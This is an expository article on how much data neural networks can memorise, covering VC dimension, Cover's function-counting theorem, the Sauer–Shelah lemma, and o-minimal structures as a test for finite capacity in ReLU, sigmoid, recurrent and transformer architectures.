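# How Much Data a Neural Network Can Memorise: Bounds from Parameter Count, VC Dimension and O-Minimality

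## What it means for a network to memorise data

The memorisation capacity of a neural network is the number of arbitrary input–output pairs that the network can reproduce when its parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, take suitable values. Researchers usually compare this capacity with the number of parameters. Cover (1964) determined it for a single artificial neuron in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, and from the 1960s on Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the counting theory that later researchers applied to whole networks. The theory of o-minimal structures, which comes from mathematical logic and studies collections of sets with no endless oscillation, provides a general test for whether a network's capacity is finite.

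How much data a network can memorise depends on what it means to reproduce the data. The network may have to output exact real values or only the correct one of two labels, and it may have to do this for every set of inputs or for only one favourably chosen set. These differences change the answer, sometimes by a large factor, and much of the apparent disagreement between published bounds arises because they use different definitions.

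### A network as a function of its parameters

A feedforward network passes an input x, a list of d numbers, through a sequence of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results together with a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear activation function to the total t. Two common activation functions are the threshold, which outputs 1 if t is positive and 0 otherwise, and the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which outputs max(0, t). Vershynin (2020), in *Memory Capacity of Neural Networks with Threshold and ReLU Activations*, treats the weights and biases as free parameters and the architecture, meaning the wiring and the activation functions, as fixed.

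The network's output on input x is f(x; θ), where θ is the list of all P parameters. Each choice of θ gives one function of x, so the architecture defines a family of functions, and capacity is a property of that family.

As an example, take a network that sorts 28 × 28-pixel greyscale images into two classes. It has d = 784 inputs, two hidden layers of width w = 256 with ReLU activations, and one output unit with no activation. Its depth, counting layers of weights, is L = 3. A positive output means label 1 and a negative output label 0. The example network's parameters add up as follows.

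| Layer | Weights | Biases | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 inputs to 256 units | 200,704 | 256 | 200,960 |
| 256 units to 256 units | 65,536 | 256 | 65,792 |
| 256 units to 1 output | 256 | 1 | 257 |
| Whole network | 266,496 | 513 | 267,009 |

So P = 267,009, and about three quarters of the parameters sit between the pixels and the first hidden layer.

### Memorising, shattering and counting labellings

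An architecture memorises (or fits) N pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N) if some setting θ gives f(xᵢ; θ) = yᵢ for every i. In Vershynin's example, the data are pictures of cats and dogs, labelled 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and the architecture memorises them if some choice of weights gives every picture its correct label. The definition does not specify how to find θ or what the network does with any other picture.

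A small case is the straight line f(x; θ) = θ₁x + θ₂, which has P = 2. It memorises any two pairs with different inputs, but three such pairs only when they are collinear. If only the sign of the output matters, it can also fit some labels that are not collinear, such as 0, 0, 1 on the inputs 1, 2, 3. It cannot produce 0, 1, 0 on those inputs, because a straight line changes sign at most once.

There are 2^N ways to assign two labels to N inputs, and each assignment is called a dichotomy. An architecture shatters a set of N inputs if it can realise all 2^N dichotomies. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the architecture shatters. *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* (Sutherland, 2025) illustrates this with circles in the plane, where points inside the circle get label 1 and points outside get label 0. Circles can realise every labelling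 of three points at the corners of an equilateral triangle, but not of three points in a row, because no circle contains the two ends without the middle. The VC dimension is still 3, because only one set of three has to be shattered and circles shatter no set of four.

Shattering is all or nothing, and the growth function gives a finer measure. It is the largest number of distinct labellings that the architecture can produce on any N inputs. Taking the maximum removes the dependence on a particular data set. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) point out that the number of labellings for a given data set is hard to compute and changes with the data. As an example, take the rule "label 1 if x ≥ a", with the single parameter a. On N distinct numbers, a determines only where the labels switch from 0 to 1, so the growth function is N + 1. For ten inputs that is 11 of the 1,024 possible labellings.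 The rule shatters any one point but no pair, so its VC dimension is 1.

A further condition on the inputs is that they are in general position, meaning that they avoid certain exceptional arrangements, such as three points on one line in the plane. The exact list of exceptions depends on the architecture. Points drawn at random from a smooth distribution satisfy the condition with probability one. However, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) argue in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that it usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures, as images of handwritten digits plausibly do.

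General position also allows two inputs to be arbitrarily close together. The separation δ of a data set is the smallest distance between any two of its inputs. For the inputs 0, 0.3 and 1, δ is 0.3. The separation is meaningful only if the inputs lie in a region of bounded size, because multiplying all inputs by ten also multiplies δ by ten, and a network can undo the change by dividing its first-layer weights by ten.

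Vershynin shows why threshold networks need the inputs to be separated. If the inputs lie on a straight line, each threshold unit in the first hidden layer cuts the line at no more than one point, so m units cut it into at most m + 1 pieces. Later layers receive the same values for all inputs within a piece. If the labels alternate along the line, N inputs therefore need at least N − 1 first-layer units, however many parameters the rest of the network has. In a bounded region, separation limits how many inputs can lie on one line. ReLU units pass on the size of a positive input, and ReLU networks need only distinct inputs.

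### Several questions in one

The question "how many pairs can a network fit?" has at least five versions. In the first four, parameters that fit the pairs only need to exist. They can have unlimited precision and be arbitrarily hard to find.

| What the question asks for | Required output | Inputs | Parameters that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | Any N real numbers | Any N distinct inputs | Any that exist |
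| VC dimension | All 2^N labellings | Some favourable set of N inputs | Any that exist |
| Labels in general position | All 2^N labellings | Every set of N inputs in general position | Any that exist |
| Labels under separation | All 2^N labellings | Every δ-separated set of N inputs of bounded size | Any that exist |
| Training | The values or labels in the data | The data set at hand | Only those that the training algorithm reaches |

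An architecture that shatters every set of N inputs in general position shatters at least one set of N inputs, so the largest such N cannot exceed the VC dimension. Vershynin uses the same reasoning to bound what he calls memory capacity, the largest N for which the architecture can memorise general data. An architecture that shatters one set of N inputs may not shatter every such set in general position. *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) distinguishes shattering one set from shattering all sets of distinct points, and Sontag (1997), in *Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position'*, studies the version that excludes exceptional arrangements.

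The example network shows the gap between "some" and "every". Suppose that all the images lie on one line in the 784-dimensional input space, so that a single number t locates each of them. Every unit in the first hidden layer then receives a slope times t plus a constant. Two numbers per unit, 512 in all, therefore describe what the first layer can do, instead of 200,960. On such data the network is equivalent to one with 66,561 parameters. Vershynin makes this observation for general networks, and it is one reason he leaves the first layer out of his parameter count. Data on a line are an extreme case, but a bound that holds for every set of distinct inputs has to cover them.

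Fitting exact values is at least as hard as fitting labels on the same inputs, since a network that can produce any real numbers can produce positive and negative ones. Successful training is a stronger requirement than the existence of a solution, because an algorithm may miss a solution that exists. Vershynin's survey of the field separates the two questions. His own theorem concerns existence, while much other work tries to explain why gradient descent, the standard training method, so often brings very large networks to perfect accuracy on their training data. Experiments on random labels bear on the training question, and their results depend on the particular algorithm as well as the architecture.

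### One threshold unit, worked in full

Nearly all of this has an exact answer for a single threshold unit. A unit with d weights and no bias has P = d. It gives label 1 where θ·x > 0 and label 0 where θ·x < 0, and a labelling counts only if θ·x is nonzero for every input. A bias is equivalent to a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so a unit with a bias on points in the plane is the case d = 3.

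General position for this unit means that every d of the input vectors are linearly independent (or all of them, if there are fewer than d). For N such inputs, the number of labellings that the unit can produce is

D(N, d) = 2 · Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} C(N−1, k),

where C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient "n choose k", equal to zero when k exceeds n. The result usually goes by the name of Cover's function-counting theorem, after his journal article of 1965. Cover himself credited several earlier authors with proofs, and traced their geometry to Schläfli. What he added was a new proof, an extension to curved boundaries and the idea of reading a capacity off the formula.

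*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short version of the proof, which adds one input at a time. Each labelling of N inputs that the unit can produce corresponds to an open cone of weight vectors θ in d-dimensional space. When a new input x′ is added, the weight vectors with θ·x′ = 0 form a flat (d−1)-dimensional surface through the origin. If this surface cuts the cone, the cone contains weights on both sides, so x′ can take either label. If it misses the cone, the label of x′ is already determined. The number of labellings therefore grows by the number of cones that the surface cuts.

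How many does it cut? Exactly as many as there are labellings of the old inputs by weight vectors lying in the surface. Those vectors have only d − 1 degrees of freedom, and what matters about each old input is its projection onto the surface. The projections are again in general position. This gives the recursion

D(N+1, d) = D(N, d) + D(N, d−1),

with D(1, d) = 2, because a single input can take either label, and D(N, 0) = 0. It is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle, and the sum of binomial coefficients above solves it.

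For d = 3 the formula simplifies to N² − N + 2.

| N | Labellings the unit can produce | All labellings, 2^N | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 4 | 14 | 16 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 22 | 32 | 68.8% |
| 6 | 32 | 64 | 50% |
| 8 | 58 | 256 | 22.7% |
| 12 | 134 | 4,096 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 382 | 1,048,576 | 0.04% |

The row for N = 4 can be pictured as four points at the corners of a square, separated by a straight line. The line can produce every labelling except the two in which diagonally opposite corners share a label and neighbours differ. If one point moves inside the triangle formed by the other three, the two impossible labellings become those in which the inner point has one label and the outer three have the other. As long as the points stay in general position, their arrangement affects which labellings are possible but not how many.

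The total is lower when the points are not in general position. Suppose three of the four points lie on one line and the fourth lies off it. The three can take 6 of their 8 labellings, because the middle point's label cannot differ from those of both ends. The fourth can take either label in each case, so the total is 12. Häberle and Bölcskei prove that when 0 < s < r, the count lies strictly between D(N, s) and D(N, r), where r is the rank of the input vectors and s is the largest number such that every s of them are linearly independent. For these four points (with the constant input 1 included), s = 2 and r = 3, so the bounds are 8 and 14.

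For N ≤ d, the sum contains every binomial coefficient C(N−1, k), so it equals 2^(N−1) and the unit can produce all 2^N labellings. At N = d + 1, some labelling always fails, whatever the inputs. Sutherland's argument uses the fact that d + 1 vectors in d dimensions satisfy some relation Σ αᵢxᵢ = 0 with coefficients that are not all zero. The unit cannot produce any labelling that assigns 1 where αᵢ is positive and 0 where it is negative, because the weights would have to make every nonzero term αᵢ(θ·xᵢ) positive, yet the terms must add up to zero. The VC dimension of the unit is therefore exactly d.

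At N = 2d the sum runs over the lower half of the coefficients C(2d−1, k), which are symmetric, so the unit can produce exactly half of all labellings. Cover took two patterns per adjustable weight as the natural capacity because the transition becomes sharp as d grows. The share of labellings the unit can produce equals the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d − 1 heads, and for large d that probability drops from nearly one to nearly zero in a narrow band around N = 2d. For a unit with a bias on 784 pixels, d is 785 and the halfway point is N = 1,570. For inputs in general position, the unit can produce about 99.5 per cent of labellings at N = 1,470 and about 0.7 per cent at N = 1,670.

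The simplest unit already has two capacities, a VC dimension of d and a Cover capacity of 2d. They differ because the VC dimension requires the unit to fit all labellings of the inputs, while Cover's capacity requires it to fit only most of them. Choosing favourable inputs does not help, because the unit shatters every set of d inputs in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei describe the VC dimension as an existential threshold and Cover's capacity as a universal one, which holds for almost all data sets. That is right in general, but it does not explain the factor of two for a single unit.

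Two other questions from the table are easy to answer for a single unit. Without the threshold, the output is the real number θ·x, and fitting N exact values means solving N linear equations in d unknowns. This is possible for any targets up to N = d. For larger N, the targets must satisfy a linear relation, which arbitrary targets almost never do. Cover notes that the standard training procedure for a threshold unit finds a separating weight vector in finitely many steps whenever one exists. Because training always succeeds when a solution exists, the single unit is a poor guide to networks with hidden layers.

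Cover's count also applies to any family of surfaces whose equation is linear in its parameters. Quadratic curves in the plane have six coefficients, so they can produce every labelling of six points, provided that the six do not lie on one such curve, and half of all labellings of twelve points in general position. A network with a hidden layer falls outside this class because its output weights multiply quantities that depend on other weights. Vershynin quotes a 1989 remark by Mitchison and Durbin that the capacity of a multilayer network can vary between sets of inputs even when all of them are in general position. Therefore, no formula in N and P alone can give the exact count, and researchers have to use bounds instead.

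### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

One bound holds for every architecture with finite VC dimension, whatever its internal structure. Let V be the VC dimension. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the growth function at N is at most

Σ_{i=0}^{V} C(N, i),

and for N ≥ V this sum is at most (eN/V)^V, where e ≈ 2.718. Up to N = V the growth function equals 2^N by definition. After that it can grow no faster than a polynomial of degree V. Nothing lies in between: an architecture cannot, for instance, fall just short of shattering every large set and still produce 2^(N/2) labellings for all N.

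Sutherland derives the lemma from a result by Pajor. On any finite set S of inputs, the number of labellings that an architecture produces is at most the number of subsets of S that it shatters, counting the empty set. For example, on the inputs 1, 2, 3, the rule "label 1 if x ≥ a" produces four labellings and shatters four subsets, the empty set and the three single points. The lemma follows because a shattered subset has at most V elements, and the sum above counts all subsets of that size or smaller.

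Pajor's statement has a short proof by induction on the number of labellings. The claim holds for a single labelling, which shatters the empty set. With two or more labellings, we choose an input x on which some of them disagree, and split them into those that give x the label 1 and those that give it 0. The claim holds for each part by induction. If both parts shatter a subset T, adding their counts includes T twice. But the full collection then also shatters T together with x, which neither part shatters because x has only one label in each. This additional subset makes up for counting T twice.

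The bound is exact for the one-parameter rule, where V = 1 and the sum is N + 1. For the threshold unit with d = 3, it overestimates the count, giving 42 at N = 6, where the true count is 32, and 1,351 at N = 20, where the true count is 382. The compact form (eN/V)^V is looser still, and drops below the trivial 2^N only when N exceeds about 3.1V. These overestimates matter little when N is much larger than V. For example, when N = 10V, an architecture can produce at most about 2^(4.8V) of the 2^(10V) labellings.

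If the growth function is less than 2^N for some N, the architecture shatters no set of N inputs, so its VC dimension is below N. We can therefore bound the VC dimension of the example network by bounding the number of labellings its 267,009 parameters can produce on N inputs, then finding an N for which the bound is less than 2^N.

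## Checking that a network's capacity is finite

Counting labellings limits capacity only if the count eventually falls below 2^N, and for some families with a single parameter it never does. The standard example is the rule "label 1 if sin(ax) > 0, and label 0 otherwise", whose only parameter is a. For instance, a = 1011π gives the inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 the labels 0, 1 and 0, because sin(ax) is negative, positive and negative at those inputs.

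| Input x | ax | Same angle within one turn | sin(ax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101.1π | 1.1π | negative |
| 0.01 | 10.11π | 0.11π | positive |
| 0.001 | 1.011π | 1.011π | negative |

For the inputs 10^−1, 10^−2, …, 10^−N and any labels, the formula is

a = π · (1 + Σ 10^i),

where the sum runs over those i for which the input 10^−i has label 0. On the input 10^−j, every term with i > j contributes an even multiple of π to ax, which leaves the sine unchanged. The term with i = j, present only when the label is 0, contributes exactly π and reverses the sign. The remaining terms, together with the leading 1, contribute more than 0 and less than π/9, too little to change the sign. One parameter therefore shatters N inputs for every N, and the VC dimension is infinite.

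The digits of a/π list the labels, so each additional example needs one more digit. A parameter of fixed precision would soon run out of digits, but the definition of VC dimension allows the parameter to be any real number.

*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) gives the same family as an example on the positive integers. With inputs 10, 100 and 1,000, a = 0.1011π produces the labels in the table. Unlike the first version, which keeps the inputs small and lets a grow, this one keeps a below π and lets the inputs grow. The product ax is unbounded in both, so the sine can pass through any number of periods.

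If the inputs are integers from 1 to some maximum m, the capacity is finite again. Adding 2π to a changes ax by a multiple of 2π, so only values of a between 0 and 2π matter. In that range, sin(ax) is zero at 2x values of a. For N inputs there are at most 2Nm such values, which cut the range into at most 2Nm intervals, so there are at most 4Nm labellings (counting the cut points). For m = 1,000,000 and N = 27, 4Nm is less than 2^N, the number of labellings needed to shatter N inputs, so the VC dimension is at most 26. For whole two-layer sine networks on bounded integer inputs, Huang and Li prove that a many-class counterpart of the VC dimension is at most proportional to the number of parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

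### Fitting every finite set with a few parameters

A family with infinite VC dimension shatters some set of every finite size, but it need not shatter most sets. *Structure of universal formulas* (Yarotsky, 2023) shows that the two-parameter family c·sin(ωx) shatters almost every finite set of inputs. Real numbers are rationally independent if no combination of them with integer coefficients equals zero unless all the coefficients are zero. On rationally independent inputs, c·sin(ωx) can come as close as desired to any list of real values. The proof uses Leopold Kronecker's nineteenth-century theorem that, as ω runs through the real numbers, the angles ωx₁, …, ωx_N come arbitrarily close, up to whole turns, to every combination of N angles. Inputs drawn at random from a smooth distribution are rationally independent with probability one.

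Equally spaced inputs are an exception. Let f(x) = c·sin(ωx), and let x₁, …, x₅ have equal gaps v. A trigonometric identity gives

f(x_{k−1}) + f(x_{k+1}) = 2cos(ωv) · f(x_k).

Suppose the five signs were +, +, +, −, +. For k = 2, the left side and f(x₂) are both positive, so cos(ωv) must be positive. For k = 4, the left side is positive and f(x₄) is negative, so cos(ωv) must be negative. It cannot be both, so no choice of c and ω produces this pattern.

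Yarotsky asks which networks of fixed size, with a single input between 0 and 1, can approximate arbitrary values on *every* finite set of inputs. The answer depends on how many times a signal passes through a transcendental activation, such as the sine or the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^−t), as opposed to a piecewise polynomial one such as ReLU. If every path from input to output contains at most one transcendental unit, then the network's outputs on some number of equally spaced inputs satisfy a fixed polynomial equation, whatever the parameters. Most lists of values violate this equation, so the network cannot approximate them. This holds even for a single layer of sines, whose VC dimension is infinite.

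A second layer of sines removes the obstacle. The formula

c · sin(c₁ · sin(ω₁x + h₁)) + h

has five parameters and can approximate any values on any finite set of distinct inputs. For almost all ω₁ and h₁ the inner sine moves the inputs, equally spaced or not, to rationally independent positions, and the outer sine can then fit them. Yarotsky also proves that these functions cannot approximate every continuous function on the whole interval. He considers this combination especially dangerous for generalisation, because such a model can fit any training set while remaining far from the true function between the training points. Some specially built activations lack even this limitation. *Surprising Properties of Two-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* describes one with which a two-hidden-layer network of width proportional to d can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region.

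### A smooth, increasing activation with infinite capacity

Few networks use the sine as an activation, but smooth, increasing activations can also give a network infinite VC dimension. In 1992 Sontag constructed one with which networks of only two units can compute every Boolean function of n inputs, for every n, if the weights are large enough. Karpinski and Macintyre note in *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks* (1997) that the VC dimension can be infinite even if the increasing activation is real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series represents it near every point.

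The following function is an example:

σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) + 0.01 · t³ · e^(−t²) · sin t.

It is the sigmoid plus a small ripple. The ripple never exceeds 0.005, and σ is increasing because the sigmoid's slope is everywhere larger than the ripple's. The sigmoid's values at t and −t add up to 1, while the ripple has the same value at both. Therefore

σ(t) + σ(−t) − 1 = 0.02 · t³ · e^(−t²) · sin t,

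and for positive t this has the sign of sin t. Now take a network with two hidden units whose incoming weights are a and −a, and an output unit that adds their values and subtracts 1. On positive inputs this network gives exactly the labels of the rule sin(ax) > 0, so its VC dimension is infinite.

The example has no practical use, because at t = 10 the ripple is already smaller than 10^−42 and ordinary computer arithmetic would round it away. But it shows that an activation function can be bounded, increasing and analytic, and look like the sigmoid on a graph, and still give a fixed network infinite VC dimension. The relevant difference from the sigmoid, which always gives a fixed network finite VC dimension, is that the ripple changes sign infinitely often.

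### O-minimal structures

Logicians have a precise condition that excludes endless oscillation. A structure is a collection of subsets of the line, the plane, three-dimensional space and so on. Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample Complexity*, use these axioms:

1. The collection contains every semialgebraic set, that is, every set that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe, joined by "and" and "or".
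2. With any two sets in the same space, it contains their union, their intersection and their complements.
3. With any two sets A and B, it contains the product A × B.
4. With any set in n + 1 dimensions, it contains the set's projection onto the first n coordinates.

The structure is o-minimal if it also satisfies a fifth condition: every subset of the line that it contains is a finite union of points and intervals. The "o" stands for "order". A set is definable if it belongs to the structure, and a function f is definable if its graph, the set of all pairs (x, f(x)), is definable.

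Kinn and Petersen (2026) explain in *Fast approximation and learning of binary classification tasks in o-minimal structures* how the axioms match the operations of logic. Union, intersection and complement correspond to "or", "and" and "not". Projection corresponds to "there exists", because a point lies in the projection of a set exactly when restoring the dropped coordinate with some value gives a point in the set. "For all" needs no axiom of its own, since it means "there does not exist an exception". So a set is definable whenever a finite formula can describe it using definable functions, comparisons, logical connectives and quantifiers over the real numbers.

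Quantifiers over the integers are not available, because the integers are infinitely many separate points on the line and no o-minimal structure contains such a set. No o-minimal structure contains the sine function on the whole line either, because its zeros, the integer multiples of π, also form such a set.

The fifth condition is the hard one to establish. Starting from a few chosen functions, we can always add the sets that the first four conditions require, but repeated projections and complements might produce subsets of the line that violate the fifth. Each new class of functions needs a theorem to rule this out.

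| Structure | What it contains | Network components |
|---|---|---|
| Semialgebraic sets | Polynomials, roots and piecewise combinations of them | Threshold, ReLU, convolution, max pooling, normalisation |
| Real field with exp | In addition, e^t and the logarithm | Sigmoid, tanh, softplus, softmax |
| Real field with restricted analytic functions | Semialgebraic sets, and analytic functions on bounded boxes | Sine and cosine over a bounded range |
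| Both together | Everything above | Transformers with a fixed sequence length |

For semialgebraic sets the theorem goes back to Alfred Tarski. Alex Wilkie proved it for the exponential function in a 1996 paper that had circulated earlier, and Lou van den Dries and Chris Miller proved it for restricted analytic functions and exp together. The combined case needed its own proof because two o-minimal structures need not fit inside a common one.

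Some activations need a still larger o-minimal structure. GELU, which many language models use, multiplies t by the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Kratsios and colleagues place it in a structure that Patrick Speissegger obtained in 1999 by adding Pfaffian functions, which are solutions of certain chains of differential equations. Programmers often replace GELU with an approximation that uses tanh and needs only exp.

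### Why "restricted" matters

The class of analytic functions is too broad to guarantee finite capacity, as the sine and the rippled sigmoid show. Restricted analytic functions avoid the problem. Such a function is analytic on an open region that contains a closed, bounded box, but only its values inside the box are used. Kinn and Petersen use the box from −1 to 1 in each coordinate and set the function to zero outside it.

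A restricted analytic function of one variable has finitely many zeros in its closed, bounded interval, unless it is zero everywhere there. If it had infinitely many, they would accumulate at some point of the interval, and an analytic function whose zeros accumulate where it is analytic is zero throughout.

A bounded domain alone would not be enough for this argument. The function sin(1/t) is analytic for 0 < t < 1, but it oscillates infinitely often as t approaches 0. It is not restricted analytic, because it has no analytic extension to a region containing t = 0. Definable functions need not be smooth. ReLU has a kink and the threshold function has a jump, but both are semialgebraic. An unbounded domain is not a problem in itself either, since e^t grows without limit but never oscillates.

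### The procedure

To check an architecture, we write each component as a function of both its inputs and its parameters, then look for a single o-minimal structure in which all these functions are definable. If one exists, and the network consists of finitely many components in a fixed arrangement without loops, then the whole network is definable in that structure as a function f(x; θ) of all its inputs and parameters.

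The parameters must be treated as variables, because capacity depends on what the network can fit as they change. For each fixed a, the function sin(ax) on the interval from 0 to 1 is restricted analytic and therefore definable. As a function of both a and x, it is not definable if a is unbounded, because setting x = 1 gives the sine on the whole line. Yarotsky similarly states that formulas built from arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms, sines and arcsines have finite VC dimension if the argument of every sine stays in one bounded interval for all parameter values.

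The axioms allow the operations needed to compose two functions. If y = g(x) and z = h(y), the graph of the composition is the set of pairs (x, z) for which there is a y with (x, y) in the graph of g and (y, z) in the graph of h. Products, an intersection and a projection produce this set from the two graphs. Kratsios and colleagues repeat this step through the network, from its inputs to its outputs.

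In the example network, the weighted sums in each layer are polynomials in the inputs and parameters. The graph of ReLU consists of the pairs (t, 0) with t < 0 and the pairs (t, t) with t ≥ 0. The network is therefore a semialgebraic function of 267,793 real variables, the 784 pixels and the 267,009 parameters. Comparing its output with zero adds one polynomial inequality.

### Attention, normalisation and position codes

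A transformer, the architecture of most language models, takes a sequence of T vectors x₁, …, x_T, one for each position in the text. Its characteristic component is the attention layer, which replaces each vector by a weighted average of transformed versions of all T vectors. With three matrices of parameters, Q, K and V, the output at position i is

Σ_j α_ij · V x_j, where α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_ℓ exp(s_iℓ) and s_ij = (Q x_i) · (K x_j) / c.

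Here c is a fixed constant and both sums run over the T positions. The score s_ij is a polynomial in the entries of Q, K and the inputs, so its exponential is definable in the real field with exp. The denominator is a sum of T positive numbers, so it is never zero. The remaining steps are multiplication by V x_j, whose entries are also polynomials, and a finite sum. The layer is therefore definable in the real field with exp, jointly in its inputs and parameters. The same argument covers several attention heads side by side and attention limited to a window of nearby positions.

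A normalisation layer rescales its inputs to a standard mean and spread. It subtracts the mean μ from each input, divides by √(v + ε), where v is the variance and ε is a small positive constant, then multiplies by one parameter and adds another. The mean and variance are polynomials in the inputs. The square root is semialgebraic because y = √(v + ε) means that y ≥ 0 and y² = v + ε. The denominator is never zero because ε is positive. Normalisation is therefore semialgebraic.

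An attention layer by itself ignores the order of its inputs, so many transformers add a position code to each vector. This code is a list of sines and cosines of the position t, such as sin(ωt) for several frequencies ω. If the frequencies are fixed and t takes only the values 1, …, T, the code's graph is a finite set of points and hence semialgebraic. If t varies continuously over a bounded range, the code is a restricted analytic function. Kratsios and colleagues add that frequencies adjusted in training must also stay within a bounded set, since otherwise ωt is unbounded and the code involves the sine on the whole line.

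For whole-number positions, however, that restriction does not reduce capacity. Adding 2π to ω leaves sin(ωt) unchanged at every integer t, as in the integer version of the opening example. If ω appears nowhere else in the network, restricting it to between 0 and 2π therefore loses no functions. A network can fail the test as written but pass when rewritten in an equivalent form, so definability is sufficient for finite capacity but not necessary.

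Other standard components are also definable. An embedding table, which assigns a vector of parameters to each word of a finite vocabulary, is semialgebraic. So is the rule that sends an input to the few best-scoring sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model. A deep equilibrium layer outputs the solution z of an equation z = F(x, z), which no fixed sequence of operations computes. The layer is still definable when F is definable and the solution is unique, because the equation describes the layer's graph.

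The check should also cover any function applied to the network's output. Kratsios and colleagues give the example of the linear function ax, with a between 0 and 2π, followed by a loss function (the measure of error) that contains a sine. The linear functions alone have finite capacity, but combined with this loss they may not, because the sine of ax over unbounded inputs is the same as the opening example.

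### Recurrence and sequences of unlimited length

The procedure applies to a fixed, finite number of operations. A recurrent network repeats the same operations for each element of a sequence, feeding its state back in, so the number of operations grows with the length of the input. For sequences of at most k elements, one can write out all k steps as a feedforward network and check that network, but no single definable function covers every k.

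A one-parameter example shows that capacity can then be infinite even with ReLU. Let the state h start at a parameter θ between 0 and 1, and let each element of the sequence, whatever it is, change the state to

2·max(0, h) − 4·max(0, h − ½).

This equals 2h on the lower half of the interval and 2 − 2h on the upper half, so each half is stretched over the whole interval. A sequence gets the label 1 if its final state exceeds ½. The inputs are one sequence of each length from 1 to N. To fit arbitrary labels, we choose a final state for the longest sequence in the half that its label requires, and work backwards. Every state has one predecessor in each half, so at each step we can pick the one in the half that the next shorter sequence's label requires. The last step back gives θ, so one parameter shatters N sequences for every N. After k steps, the state as a function of θ is still semialgebraic,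 but it has 2^k straight pieces, so no bound on the number of pieces holds for all k.

Koiran and Sontag (1998), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of recurrent neural networks*, determined how capacity depends on the length k for networks with P weights. Their bounds leave out constant factors.

| Activation | VC dimension at least | VC dimension at most |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed nonlinear polynomial | Pk | Pk |
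| Piecewise polynomial, such as ReLU | Pk | P²k |
| Tanh | Pk | P⁴k² |
| Threshold | P log(k/P) | the smaller of Pk log(Pk) and P² + P log(Pk) |

All the lower bounds grow with k while P stays fixed. The logarithmic growth for threshold units reflects how little information such a unit passes from one step to the next. The capacity is finite for each fixed length but infinite when the length is unlimited.

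Transformers raise a similar issue. The attention layer is definable for each fixed length T, but its formula changes with T because it contains T terms. The procedure therefore gives a separate finite capacity for each maximum length, but does not show whether capacity is finite for a transformer that accepts texts of any length. Similarly, Kratsios and colleagues cover looped transformers, which pass their data through the same layers repeatedly, only up to a fixed number of passes.

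### From definability to a finite VC dimension

The fifth condition ensures that every definable subset of the line is a union of finitely many points and intervals. For a definable family of such sets, a single bound on the number of pieces holds for the whole family. If a set of pairs (θ, x) is definable, with x a point on the line, then there is a number K such that, for every θ, the values of x paired with θ form a union of at most K points and intervals. Logicians call this uniform finiteness. It follows from the cell decomposition theorem, by which every definable set divides into finitely many simple pieces called cells.

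The sine family lacks this property. On the interval from 0 to 1, the set where sin(ax) > 0 consists of about a/(2π) intervals. This number is finite for each a, but it grows without limit as a increases, so no single K bounds it for all a.

Suppose the inputs lie on a line and, for every θ, those with label 0 form at most K pieces. Then the VC dimension is at most 2K, however many parameters there are. To prove this, take any 2K + 1 inputs in increasing order and alternate their labels, starting and ending with 0. Inputs with label 1 separate the K + 1 inputs with label 0, so these would need K + 1 pieces. No setting of the parameters can therefore produce this labelling.

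For inputs in many dimensions, we look at the parameters instead. With a single parameter θ, each input x determines the set of θ that give x the label 1. By uniform finiteness, this set has at most K pieces, with the same K for every x, so it has at most 2K endpoints. N inputs therefore give at most 2KN endpoints, which divide the line into at most 2KN + 1 open intervals. No label changes within an interval, so each interval and each endpoint gives one labelling, and the family has at most 4KN + 1 labellings. For K = 10 and N = 9, this bound is 361, which is less than 2^9 = 512, so the VC dimension is at most 8.

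For a network with P parameters, each input divides the P-dimensional parameter space into the settings that give it label 1 and those that give it label 0. Kratsios and colleagues use cell decomposition to show that N inputs produce at most C·N^P labellings, where C depends on the architecture but not on N or the choice of inputs. For large enough N, this is fewer than the 2^N possible labellings, so the VC dimension is finite. The argument holds for weights of any size, whereas many other methods need bounded weights because they measure how much space the possible parameters occupy, which is infinite when the weights are unbounded.

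### A general theorem without a rate

Model theorists had long studied formulas with the "independence property", meaning that the sets a formula defines can separate arbitrarily large finite collections of points in every possible way. In 1992 Michael Laskowski pointed out that a formula has this property exactly when the family of sets it defines has infinite VC dimension. Formulas in o-minimal structures do not have the property, so every family of sets definable in such a structure has finite VC dimension.

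Angus Macintyre and Eduardo Sontag applied this to neural networks in 1993. The sigmoid is definable from the exponential function, so Wilkie's theorem implies that every fixed sigmoid network has finite VC dimension. Karpinski and Macintyre credit Macintyre and Sontag with the first proof of this, and they later proved an explicit polynomial bound on the VC dimension without using o-minimality.

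Kratsios and colleagues extended the list of components to those of current architectures. Their theorem covers every fixed, finite feedforward architecture whose components are all definable in one o-minimal structure, including standard convolutional networks, graph networks of finite size and transformers with a fixed sequence length. Each of these has finite sample complexity. For any tolerance and any acceptable probability of failure, a finite number of independently drawn examples is enough to ensure that, except with that probability, the error on the sample is within the tolerance of the true error for all parameter settings at once. The same number works for every distribution of the data. For two labels, it is at most proportional to the sum of the VC dimension and the logarithm of one over the failure probability, divided by the square of the tolerance. They also proved a similar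 result for real-valued outputs when the loss is definable and bounded.

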